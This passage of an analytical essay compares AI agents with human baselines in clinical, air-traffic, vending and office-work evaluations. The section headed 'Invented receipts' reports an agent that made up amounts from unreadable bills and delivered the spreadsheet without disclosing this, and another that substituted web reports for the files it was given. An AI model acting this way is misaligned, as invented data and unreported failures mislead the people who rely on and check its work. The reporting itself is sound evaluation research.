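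Kather answered that the team had asked the physicians to prescribe the drugs and not to defer the job, but accepted that the shorthand was common practice. When the team rescored the results with full credit for the shorthand, the board-certified physicians' score rose from 0.9% to 12.5%, and the mixed group's from 5.6% to 18.1%. MIRA's score was 95.2%. The shorthand explains only a small part of the gap, since in most cases the physicians had neither listed the drugs nor written an instruction to continue them.

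Kather's explanation is that emergency doctors put the acute problem first and leave the medication list to a ward doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist. He cites one study in which compiling a full list took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency physicians spent 2.2 minutes per hour on such work. The explanation is plausible and fits the fact that the physicians rarely entered a wrong drug. About 99% of the home drugs they recorded were in the hospital's list. The revised paper moves the result to the supplement, calls it a measure of how complete the documentation was, and says it should not count as evidence of clinical superiority.

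In the second round, a referee wrote that the board-certified group still "diverged" from the hospital record in 11.5% of medication decisions, even with credit for the shorthand. The referee suggested that several treatments might be acceptable, which would make the record too narrow a standard, or that the simulation might have left out information the physicians needed. Kather rejected both explanations and repeated the one about workflow. The referee probably misread the 11.5%, which looks like an earlier value for the share of home drugs that this group recorded. In the final supplement, that share is 12.5% under the same generous scoring, so the group's divergence from the hospital's list was closer to 87%. Neither the later reports nor the replies correct the figure.

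The physicians and the agent had the same tools and were supposed to do the same task, but the agent treated its prompt as the complete description of the job, while the physicians relied on their knowledge of who does what in a hospital. That was sensible in a real department, but it lost them points in a simulated one that had no ward doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The same problem can arise outside medicine. A refund clerk who leaves the stock count to the warehouse would look careless if she were scored on doing it herself.

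A similar effect may have influenced the scores for following treatment guidelines. Across 495 prescribing decisions, MIRA followed the guideline in 81% and the board-certified physicians in 50%. The gap was large for painkillers in appendicitis (92% for MIRA, 24% for the physicians), where a real patient would be complaining of pain and a nurse would be asking for an order. MIRA scored somewhat higher on blood thinners for pulmonary embolism (97% against 87%), and the physicians did slightly better on antibiotics for gallbladder inflammation (71% against 82%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The effect less easily explains why the physicians also scored far lower on antibiotics for urinary infections (78% against 22%), since antibiotics are central to treating them.

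### Blood tests

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values that the hospital had measured in the first day, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the mixed group. A typical case had about 36 values on record, so the agent requested roughly 18 and the board-certified group roughly 10. One referee read this as a sign of expensive over-testing. Xing told Science Media Centre Spain that the extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy, so the comparison was "not quite a level" one.

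The menu probably accounts for part of the difference. Hospitals usually sell blood tests in bundles, so one click on "complete blood count" returns a dozen or so values. The team left bundles out on purpose, because they would have made the orders look more similar to the hospital's than the underlying choices were. This gives a finer measure of what each party asked for, but it also made thorough ordering more tedious for the physicians than for MIRA. The physicians had to pick from about 250 individual values one at a time, while MIRA only had to write a list of names.

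Kather defended the agent's ordering on other grounds, noting that it requested only about half of the tests the hospital had. The tests it ordered beyond those the physicians chose were inexpensive blood values, some of which matter for safe dosing. The physicians were more likely than the agent to order scans, which cost more and can expose patients to radiation, whether or not the hospital had done them. The referee accepted this defense, and the final paper discusses adding a second agent to monitor costs.

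That answers the complaint about expense, but not Xing's point about accuracy, on which the study's evidence is inconclusive. The mixed group ordered more blood values than the board-certified group but made fewer correct diagnoses, so ordering more was not enough by itself. However, when another board-certified physician diagnosed 90 of the cases with all the initial results already in hand, every diagnosis matched the hospital's. The four who had to request each result were right 78% of the time on the full set. If the two figures are comparable, most of the physicians' errors came from not obtaining the information rather than misreading it. A simple, direct test would be to let some physicians order bundles, or to give the physicians and the agent the same results and ask only for a diagnosis.

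### The hospital record as the standard

The team graded each diagnosis against the hospital's own record. A referee objected that a discharge diagnosis can rest on facts that emerged days after the patient arrived. The team had guarded against this by choosing cases in which the first emergency department diagnosis matched the final one. Physicians who knew the recorded diagnoses then read 600 candidate cases and judged whether a doctor could have reached each diagnosis from the first day's information. They removed 26 because essential evidence was missing, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital.

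The reviewing physician's perfect agreement with the hospital's diagnoses on 90 cases was a further check on the standard. This agreement strongly supports the record if the physician did not know the diagnoses beforehand, but is only an endorsement otherwise, and Kather's reply leaves open which was the case. The selection also favoured cases with one clear answer, so the same agent and physicians would probably score lower than 87.8% and 78.1% on ordinary emergency patients.

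The record is a much poorer standard for test orders and prescriptions, because it shows what one hospital did, not what every patient needed. Some of the blood values on file came from routine bundles rather than a doctor's individual choices, and some of the drug choices date from 2008. In the supplement, Ferber and colleagues describe the recorded steps as one of many valid routes to a diagnosis, and give this as a reason for having physicians redo the cases under the agent's conditions. They also scored prescriptions against current guidelines rather than the old records. Both were good decisions. But the blood-test percentages still use the hospital's orders as the denominator, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis with ten well-chosen values would score badly on them.

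Language models did some of the scoring, including judging whether a diagnosis matched the record. They belonged to the same model family as MIRA, and a referee worried that they might favour answers phrased in their own style. The team had a board-certified physician check samples of the scoring. On diagnoses, this reviewer and the automatic judge agreed 95.2% of the time for MIRA's answers and 97.9% for the physicians' answers, and the disagreements did not favour either side. This check is fairly convincing, because scoring errors would have to be more frequent and more one-sided to produce a ten-point lead.

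Training data is harder to check because OpenAI does not disclose what GPT-4o was trained on. The data could have included MIMIC-IV records or, as Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield noted, published papers that discuss them. Kather thought direct exposure unlikely because researchers must register and sign an agreement before they can download the records, but the paper now says that overlap is possible and that the results may be an upper bound. Any overlap would help only the agent. Repeating the comparison on records written after the model's training ended would address this problem, and the authors call for studies in real hospitals.

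### The choice of people

The referees' most consequential request was about the human baseline. The first version of the paper had only the mixed group of six, and all three main referees doubted that four residents and two specialists represented the doctors who treat such patients. Kather replied that they do in Germany. The country has no board certification in emergency medicine, and residents two to four years into training provide most of the care, with senior doctors on call. The team still recruited the four board-certified physicians, had them redo all 311 cases, and made them the main comparison.

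The agent led the mixed group by about 16 percentage points and the more accurate group by about 10. The cases, the tools and the agent's answers were the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of people. The mixed group is the relevant baseline for a German hospital comparing the agent with its current night shift. A hospital that wants to check the agent against human decisions needs the more accurate group, and would probably do better still with specialists in each condition.

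*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation in which a model questions a simulated patient and orders tests, used three physicians for its human comparison. With only three, one unusually good or careless physician can shift the result considerably.

### When the same rules take more from people

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori and colleagues (2025), shows more plainly how identical conditions can put people at a disadvantage. It turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test called SDBench. The person or model starts with a short summary and asks for more information. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Each visit and medical test has a price, so SDBench measures cost along with accuracy. MIRA's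 system returned "N/A" for a test that was missing from the record, but this gatekeeper makes up a plausible result so that a missing result doesn't hint that the test was irrelevant.

Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain used the same gatekeeper as the models but could not consult search engines, reference works, AI tools or colleagues. They diagnosed about 20% of their cases correctly. Microsoft's system, which uses OpenAI's o3 model to simulate a panel of doctors, diagnosed 80% correctly and spent about 20% less on tests and visits.

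The models could not search either, but the rule took much more away from the physicians. A language model learns a large part of the medical literature in training and can still use it during the test. Doctors rely on reference works and specialists for much of that knowledge, and part of their skill is knowing when to consult them. The choice of cases added to the disadvantage. The journal picks cases because they are difficult, and they come from every branch of medicine, while the physicians were generalists who would ordinarily refer such patients to someone else. The 20% is a fair measure of how well generalists diagnose very hard cases alone and from memory, but a poor guide to how often patients with these diseases get the right diagnosis.

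The ban isolated individual ability, and without it a search engine might have led the physicians straight to the published case. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult published cases and asked for a list of up to ten possible diagnoses. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis about a third of the time when they worked from memory, and 44.4% of the time when they used search engines and standard medical references. The Google model in the study reached 59.1% alone. These clinicians read the full case and did not have to ask for each finding, so the figures do not carry over to SDBench, but they suggest that ordinary resources would close a good part, though not all, of such a gap between physicians and a model.

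Later work on AMIE, Google's medical model, has moved closer to normal conditions. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 multi-visit scenarios. AMIE matched the physicians on overall management and, as Nature Asia reports, was more precise about treatments and tests. On a separate set of questions about medication, the researchers let AMIE and the physicians consult drug references. Both improved, and AMIE kept its lead on the harder questions. The patients in the scenarios were still actors communicating by text. In a study with real patients, according to Xing, doctors produced more practical and cheaper care plans than AMIE. Practicality depends on knowing the clinic, the patient and the local options, which simulations tend to leave out.

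Identical tools are still useful for comparing reasoning. If the physicians in SDBench had used a library and the models had not, a difference in scores could have come from either the reasoning or the library. But it is a mistake to treat people's scores on an agent's tools as a measure of how well they do their jobs. (Agents can be handicapped in the same way by software designed for people.) This mistake can lead an organisation to cut its review of an agent too early, because a handicapped baseline makes the agent look better than current practice when it may not be. Many of the disagreements between people and the agent will also be human slips caused by the interface, so reviewers will spend their time on cases that reveal little about the agent.

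The sensible design has two groups of people do the same cases. One group uses the agent's tools under the agent's rules, and the other uses whatever people normally use, including their colleagues' help. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the agent's tools and rules handicap people. In the refund shop, one set of clerks would use the agent's five tools, while another would use the usual screens and could ask the warehouse. This takes twice as many human hours, which is probably why researchers seldom do it. A smaller version gives the second group only a random tenth of the cases, which is enough to reveal a large handicap but not a small one.

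### One person and a vending machine

Human runs are especially scarce on long tasks. *Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine for months without losing track of the task. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, emails suppliers, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is the business's final value. Each model had five runs. The human baseline was one person with no earlier experience of the task, who used the same tools through a chat interface and finished with $844.

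The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, so it was capable but erratic. The person did only one run, so we can't tell whether their $844 was typical for a person, lucky or poor, or whether people are steadier than models. It is also unclear how much the person would have improved on a second attempt, knowing how the suppliers behaved. The result does show that a newcomer can make a profit with these tools in a single sitting, which is useful to know about a new test, but it can't support a ranking of people and models. Testing five people once each would have taken a few working days and given at least a rough idea of how much their results vary.

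The $63,000 that people sometimes cite as the human baseline for the successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy might earn over a simulated year, and no person earned it. Andon Labs calculated it at about $206 a day for 302 days, using assumptions about which products sell and how far suppliers will lower their prices. An estimate like this is a reasonable way to show how much agents could still improve on a test. An agent that finishes with $30,000 has earned about half the estimate, but it may still have earned more than most people would.

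## Experiments that put agents on tools built for people

An organisation can instead put the agent on software that people already use. This should spare people the unfamiliar menus that hampered the physicians in the MIRA study. Two experiments published in January 2026 used software for training people. One had an agent treat virtual patients in a simulator for medical students, and the other gave two agents an exam that trainee air traffic controllers take.

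### A patient simulator for medical students

BodyInteract is a commercial program in which students treat a virtual patient shown in a three-dimensional room. They use menus to talk to the patient, monitor vital signs, order tests, give treatment and call for help. They normally have 20 minutes, and the patient can get worse while they think or wait for results. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to this program and ran the model 60 times on each of four cases. BodyInteract supplied records of 14,691 student runs on the same cases, and one emergency physician did each case once.

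The agent saw the same screen as the students through a stream of screenshots, and it could also watch scans as video and listen through the virtual stethoscope. It named the button it wanted, and a helper program pressed it and worked through any submenus, so the agent did not use a mouse. It also began each case by automatically listing every menu option. The researchers reasonably wanted to test clinical reasoning rather than skill with a mouse, but this setup gave the agent a faster way to act than the students had.

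| Case | Agent completed | Students completed | Agent's time (minutes) | Students' time (minutes) | Agent's diagnosis right | Students' diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | 100% | 95% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 97% | 91% |
| Pneumonia | 88% | 78% | 7.4 | 10.3 | 55% | 94% |
| Stroke | 98% (both) | 94% | about 4 (both) | about 7 | 97% (both) | about 82% (both) |
| Heart failure | 98% (both) | 52% | about 4 (both) | about 14 | 97% (both) | about 82% (both) |

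Meincke and colleagues report some results for stroke and heart failure only as part of an average across the three emergency cases. The entries marked "both" are the combined results for stroke and heart failure after pneumonia, the third case, is removed from that average. The students' times for stroke and heart failure come from the study's regression.

The agent completed a larger share of its runs than the students did on every case. The overall figures for the three emergency cases, 95% against 89%, understate its lead because 79% of the student runs were on the stroke case, which students found easy. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the lead at about 20 percentage points. The students' completion rates were probably inflated because many students repeated cases (640 accounts produced the 2,175 pneumonia runs) and the researchers removed runs that students had cancelled.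 However, the students' level of training is unknown, and some may have changed the time limit. The large number of runs makes the student averages precise, but only for these four cases.

The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because students had to find their way through the menus and someone using a simulator to learn has little reason to hurry.

The agent and the students had almost equal overall diagnostic scores on the emergency cases, at 83% and 84%. The agent did much better on stroke and heart failure combined, but much worse on pneumonia, where it often chose sepsis from the four options. In its logged reasoning, it accepted that the patient had pneumonia but argued that he had also developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers regard this as a sophisticated reading of the case. They may be right, and the agent did go on to give antibiotics and fluids,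 but the simulator's answer was pneumonia, and so was the physician's. Several doctors would need to judge whether the 27 answers marked wrong in 60 runs were defensible, and the study did not include such a review.

### Less talk and more tests

Each BodyInteract case comes with a list of recommended things to ask or tell the patient. Across the three emergency cases, students covered 62% of them and the agent covered 22%. In the pneumonia case, the physician began by talking to the patient, while the agent usually began with monitoring and spoke to the patient only after starting several treatments.

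The simulator lets a user complete a case without most of this conversation with the patient, so the agent lost little by skipping it. In a hospital, a patient's answers can reveal an allergy or a worry that no test would show, and the patient needs to know what is happening. A hospital that looked only at completion rates would have missed the gap. The researchers chose not to tell the agent to behave like a physician, so a different prompt might have narrowed it.

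The researchers priced the tests from an American insurer's fee schedule. On the pneumonia and stroke cases, the agent's tests cost $660 on average and the physician's $346. The agent's average over all three emergency cases was $608, which implies about $500 for the heart failure case. Meincke and colleagues also conclude that the agent ordered fewer tests than students, but the evidence is weak because they give no cost figure for students and had no action-by-action record of the student runs.

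During each run, the researchers also asked the agent through a separate channel how likely it thought each of the four diagnoses was. They report that its confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it tracked how often the agent was right. If so, a hospital could concentrate its checks on the cases where the agent was unsure. But their main analysis can't establish this, because they grouped the agent's answers by the probability it gave to the *correct* diagnosis. Whenever that probability is above 50%, the correct diagnosis must be the agent's first choice, so their grouping guarantees the 100% accuracy they report for probabilities above 60%. A case where the agent was 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis would fall in the lowest group, as if the agent had been unsure. To test calibration, they should have grouped answers by the agent's confidence in whichever diagnosis it favoured.

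### What one expert can establish

Meincke and colleagues call the physician their gold standard. The physician completed three of the four cases and diagnosed all three correctly, but ran out of time on heart failure, a case that about half of the student runs completed. The researchers attribute this to the software. The physician had decades of experience but spent most of the 20 minutes searching through menus. In a real emergency room, a doctor would tell the staff what to do. The people in a comparison may be unfamiliar with the software, even if it was built for people.

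A single run by one expert is enough to show that a case can be solved through the interface in the time allowed. It also provides one sensible course of treatment to compare with the agent's. For example, the physician usually talked first, which drew attention to how late the agent did so in the pneumonia case.

One physician's results cannot show how often physicians succeed or how much they differ. Even for this physician, completing three cases out of four is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 20% to 99%. The difference in test costs could mean that the agent orders too much or that this physician orders unusually little. The physician had also vetted all four cases before the experiment, so the three correct diagnoses are weak evidence of how a doctor new to the cases would do. Testing ten such doctors would have taken at most 80 minutes each, plus some practice with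 the menus.

### An exam for air traffic controllers

The second experiment used an exam for human trainees as well as their simulator. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, starts trainee controllers on Area Basic, a five-month course that combines classroom study with about 30 simulator exercises in an invented block of airspace. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course's practical exercises and exam for machines and called the result Machine Basic Training. They work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute that has also planned a shadow trial on live flights.

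Instructors assess trainees on six competencies:

- Safety: keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and giving instructions that would keep them apart even if the controller gave no more.
- Controlling: steering aircraft and timing their climbs and descents so that they cross the airspace efficiently and stay inside it.
- Planning: spotting conflicts early and allowing for traffic that has yet to arrive.
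- Coordination: handing each aircraft to the neighbouring controller at the agreed place and height.
- Communication: using the correct radio phrases and managing a shared frequency.
- Human factors: attitude to training, resilience after mistakes, and similar personal qualities.

The machine version covers the first four. Carvell and colleagues settled its scope in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept as much as they could, but dropped things that would complicate the engineering and weren't central to keeping aircraft apart. The agents send text commands from a fixed list and can send several at once, whereas a trainee must speak to one pilot at a time and check that each has repeated the instruction correctly. The simulator also updates the agents' flight strips, which record each aircraft's instructions, while trainees update theirs by hand.

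These omissions probably made the exam easier in the four remaining competencies. A trainee has to plan ahead while talking and writing, and divided attention is an obvious cause of planning mistakes. A satisfactory planning grade is therefore a smaller achievement for an agent than for a trainee.

The agents could practise freely on about 30 training exercises, but the developers held back the exam exercises, just as the college does with its students. For the exam, each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each run and graded every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then read the reports together and declared each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no pass mark, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The assessor overlooks small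 isolated errors but fails a candidate who repeats them.

### Why the agents failed

The two agents were prototypes, and neither was a language model. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and from training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and uses an optimisation algorithm to keep adjusting the paths towards the most efficient safe set. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk retook it that August after its developers had revised the agent. The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in each competency.

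| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft come too close. The assessor noted that Falcon had kept aircraft apart in every exercise, but had several times left them on courses that would keep them apart only if everything went as predicted. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A program that only counted breaches of the minimum distance would have given both agents full marks. The instructors knew that a pilot may respond late or the wind may change, and that a good controller allows for both.

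In Hawk's first failure in coordination, three aircraft left the airspace at the wrong height. One was so far off that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to keep it circling until it reached the right height. Hawk's developers changed the rules to give exit heights more priority, and in August every aircraft left as agreed. They also made Hawk look for conflicts earlier, which earned it a satisfactory grade for planning. This is good evidence that instructors' comments help developers, but weaker evidence that Hawk improved in general. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so in August Hawk was apparently tested on the same exercises its developers had already received detailed feedback on.

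Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because it preferred highly optimised paths to the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. This human standard may not be the right one for a machine. The better reason to enforce it is that a human controller may have to take over at any moment and will need to understand what the agent was doing, so an agent that works under human supervision needs to be predictable. If the techniques exist only because people can follow a limited number of aircraft at once, that is a weak reason to mark a machine down for ignoring them.

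Running the exam in real time caused another difficulty. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up. The agent then struggled with longer-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power and considered the design sound. His diagnosis helps the developers decide what to fix, but it doesn't excuse the agent as tested, because controlling real aircraft also requires keeping up in real time.

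The experiment has no human baseline in the strict sense. Carvell and colleagues say that students are expected to get mostly full marks, but they do not report any students' grades. They probably could have, because they replayed 46 trainee runs of the same three exercises to check that their simulator moved aircraft as the college's does. Publishing the grades for those runs would have allowed a comparison with trainees on the same exercises instead of with an expected standard.

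### Whether instructors can grade a machine consistently

An exam grade means little if it depends on the grader, and instructors might well disagree more about a machine because its style is unfamiliar. To test for such disagreement, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each scenario independently.

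The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they ranked the runs identically. Kendall's W, which summarises the agreement of the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Two versions of a third measure, the intraclass correlation, gave similar results. These measures count as one piece of evidence, since a W of 0.64 among seven raters implies an average rho of about 0.58. The researchers also shuffled each scenario's scores at random many times, and agreement in the shuffled data never came close to the real agreement. Instructors mostly gave the group's most common grade or one near it, and they graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

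The last finding is the most valuable because it means instructors can apply their usual standard to a machine without getting confused. But overall agreement is only moderate. Beating shuffled scores is a low bar for professional examiners, and mixing weak prototypes with trainees may have made the runs easier to rank. If 0.59 is a fair estimate of one instructor's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of three instructors at about 0.81 and of seven at about 0.91. In the exam itself, only one instructor watched each run. The certified assessor's review helps, but an assessor who relies on written reports cannot notice what the instructor missed.

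Carvell and colleagues do not say whether the instructors knew which runs were the agents'. If they did, they may have been stricter or more lenient with agents in general, and could still have agreed with each other.

### What a human qualification adds

People who train controllers for a living wrote the controllers' exam, under the regulator's rules. They didn't have an agent in mind, so they had no reason to favour one. Most tests of AI agents come from researchers who build agents, and tend to measure what is easy to count. The exam also breaks the result down by competency, which helps with oversight. After August, a supervisor would know to check Hawk's separation decisions first.

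People outside the field can also understand such a result. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar routines like driving exams may build more trust in machines than technical checklists do. That trust is an advantage only if it is justified, and people could easily take a pass on a familiar exam as evidence of abilities it didn't test.

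Humans and agents can now be compared on the same simulator. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) reports that NATS has begun to assess human applicants with technology from Project Bluebird. Applicants manage simulated traffic in a series of short runs, with feedback in between. Project Bluebird has also released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source simulator on which anyone can develop and test an agent.

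### Faults that a human exam can miss

An exam tests a small part of a job, and examiners infer from it whether the candidate can do the rest. This works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A trainee who can resolve three hard traffic conflicts can almost certainly also read a label, remember an instruction from five minutes ago, and notice that the radar picture has frozen. Examiners don't test these basic skills because hardly any human candidate would fail, but an agent might.

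Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the underlying condition precisely. A test can compare two groups only if it has *measurement invariance*, which means that people or machines with the same underlying ability get the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

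Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of scores. If the condition fails, the same score can mean different things in the two groups. The main example is a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. Human averages fall near the middle of the scale, and about half the questions are worded in reverse. A language model that gives the same answer to every question therefore also scores near the middle and looks like an ordinary person.

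Sühr and colleagues mainly have intelligence and personality tests in mind, and their objection is weaker against the controllers' exam. Keeping simulated aircraft apart is a sample of the work itself, so an instructor can see that an instruction is unsafe without inferring a hidden trait. The objection is stronger when somebody uses three exercises to predict how the agent will handle the thousands of situations the exam left out. A college can check such predictions about trainees against their later careers, but agents have no such record yet. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists predictive validity, the testing specialists' term for how well a test predicts later performance, among the things a good test of an AI model should have.

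Professions already know that passing an exam doesn't show someone is fit for the job, so they also use other evidence. *Educational Measurement* (2026) describes credentialing as covering a candidate's education and training as well as exam results. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* notes that a commanding officer who declares a military pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's judgment in abnormal conditions. For trainee controllers, Area Basic is only the first stage before a licence, so an agent that passed it would have matched a beginner on part of a beginner's course.

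Some faults also matter more in an AI agent than in a person. A trainee's bad habit endangers the aircraft in one block of airspace, but copies of one agent would repeat it everywhere at once. Errors that depend on small changes in the input also matter more. Meincke and colleagues ran identical emergency cases repeatedly, and the most common sequence of first ten actions appeared in at most 8% of the runs. Three exam runs reveal little about an agent that varies this much. If it made a serious mistake in one run out of 20, it would have an 86% chance of completing all three without one.

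Agents are much easier to re-examine than people. Developers could run an agent through thousands of variations on each exercise, changing the wind, delaying the pilots' responses or corrupting the radar data, and use software to look for aircraft that come too close to each other. Instructors would then need to grade only a sample and any runs that looked odd. Human factors, the competency that was left out, also has plausible machine equivalents, such as whether an agent recovers after its own mistake and whether it hands over to a person in time. Carvell and colleagues plan to work on translating it for agents.

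IDA, an American defence research institute, proposes replacing the single exam with "evidence-based licensure". A certifying authority would license a system only for the conditions in which testing had shown it to be dependable, and evidence would accumulate as the system was developed and used. This suits agents better than a one-off exam because an update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. A human exam is still a good first test. If an agent fails at something beginners must master, its operator has a strong reason to keep checking that kind of decision. A pass justifies only moving on to harder tests.

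## Experiments with the same instructions but different ways of working

In the experiments on shared software, people and agents chose among a fixed set of tools. Most delegated work is less constrained, because a manager hands over an assignment and some files and the worker decides how to do it. Researchers have compared people and agents under these conditions in office work, finance research and online shopping. People and agents can reach the same outcome in different ways, and a comparison of final decisions would not detect the difference.

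### Sixteen office tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 professionals through the freelance site Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's web page. Four agent systems did the same tasks: the commercial ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4. The professionals could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of them used AI tools.

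The raw recordings were hard to compare. A person's session averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers had merged repeated keystrokes, while an agent's averaged 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action. The researchers therefore turned each recording into a *workflow*, a list of steps that each have a stated goal:

1. Software compares successive screenshots and starts a new segment wherever the picture changes sharply, for example when a worker moves from a browser to a spreadsheet.
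2. A language model merges neighbouring segments that belong to the same activity.
3. The model describes the goal of each segment and groups small steps into larger ones.
4. To compare two workers, the model pairs up steps that have the same purpose, and a person corrects the pairs.

According to the main text, human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. An appendix table gives 74.6% for all human-agent pairs and 84.4% for those in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. Two people's workflows shared 83.5% of their steps. The 74.6% figure is the better summary for oversight, because a supervisor also has to deal with the runs that get stuck.

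The similarity largely disappears when the work is compared in smaller steps. The agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote code, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who did not. Agents wrote code in 93.8% of cases, and most of the exceptions seem to be runs that stalled before the real work began. They used code even for slides and logos, which people made in visual programs such as PowerPoint and Figma. A person who drags a title into place sees at once whether it fits, but an agent that writes a program to draw the slide has to open the result to check, and the agents in this study were poor at visual checks.

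On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, while people charged $24.79 on average. But people scored 84.6% on the tasks' automatic checks and agents 47.3%, with the four systems ranging from 34.5% to 53.0%. The cost figures also exclude the time someone would spend checking the agent's work. If finding and fixing its mistakes takes nearly as long as doing the task, the saving of about $22 disappears.

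### Invented receipts

Some of those mistakes were hard to see. One task was to copy data from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which people found easy. An agent that could not read the images made up plausible amounts and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting figures from the annual reports it was given, so it used reports it found on the web instead. The reports were public, so this may have done little harm, but the same habit would be dangerous with a client's private accounts.

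A manager who glanced at the spreadsheet would have seen tidy rows and totals. Comparing it with a person's spreadsheet would have exposed the invented amounts, but comparing workflows might not have. Wang and colleagues found that the description of an agent's step often just repeated the user's instruction. In one case, a step was described as a script extracting data from five receipts, when the agent had made up five entries. That step would match a person's step of reading the receipts. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to check the amounts in the spreadsheet against the receipt images.

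When the researchers showed the agent how people had done the task, it went through the bills one by one and extracted the data correctly. The result depended on a step in the human procedure. Similar guidance did not help an agent that got stuck finding files in another task, probably because it already knew what to do but could not do it.

### What newer agents do

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, so its success rates are out of date, but its finding about hidden failures has held up better. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks published in June, found that agents tended to lose track of constraints, guess when they should have asked the user, and skip verification. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By November, *OS-Omni* (2026) reported that three leading models beat people on Linux tasks, although the best results were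 33.5 percentage points below people on iOS and 25.6 below on macOS. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings, as many as the task seems to have required, so counting confirmations would not have revealed that it had duplicated one booking and left another out.

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, tested whether people and agents look more alike when their behavior is described more abstractly. They compared recordings of 30 tasks by eight sighted users, eight blind users and two versions of an agent, and scored the similarity of recurring patterns from 0 to 100. For clicks and keystrokes, the standard agent scored 42.8 against the sighted users, who scored 86.2 against each other. For methods, such as opening or editing something, the scores were 73.5 and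 76.8. In 29 of the 30 tasks, the agent also finished with the same goal as most people. These results support the earlier study, and the method improves on it by using the similarity among people as the baseline at each level, which is the right comparison.

The researchers also conclude that agents leave out steps such as seeking help and recovering from mistakes. Part of their evidence is that the standard agent pursued 45 different goals over the 30 tasks, while the sighted users pursued 86. But eight people did each task and the agent did it only once, so the people had eight times as many chances to do something unusual. Comparing the agent with one person at a time would be fairer.

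### One dataset, 164 teams and 158 AI runs

A program could check the answers to most of the office tasks, but research questions often have several defensible answers, which makes a human standard harder to define. In #fincap, the Finance Crowd Analysis Project, 164 research teams received the same 720 million trade records for futures on a European share index. They tested the same six hypotheses, such as whether clients' share of trading volume had changed over time, and reported an average yearly percentage change for each.

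The teams' answers differed widely, and the project named this spread *nonstandard error*. An ordinary standard error estimates how much a result would vary across different samples of data. Nonstandard error is how much the result varies because analysts make different choices with the same data. In #fincap the two were similar in size, so a reader who saw only one team's standard error would have seriously underestimated the uncertainty.

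In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeat the exercise 158 times. The model received the same project instructions and dataset description as the human teams. It wrote a program, and the researchers' software ran it and returned any error messages until it produced six results. All figures in the table are yearly changes in per cent, and "spread" is the width of the middle half of the results.

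| Subject of the hypothesis | Median: AI / people | Spread: AI / people | Range: AI | Range: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
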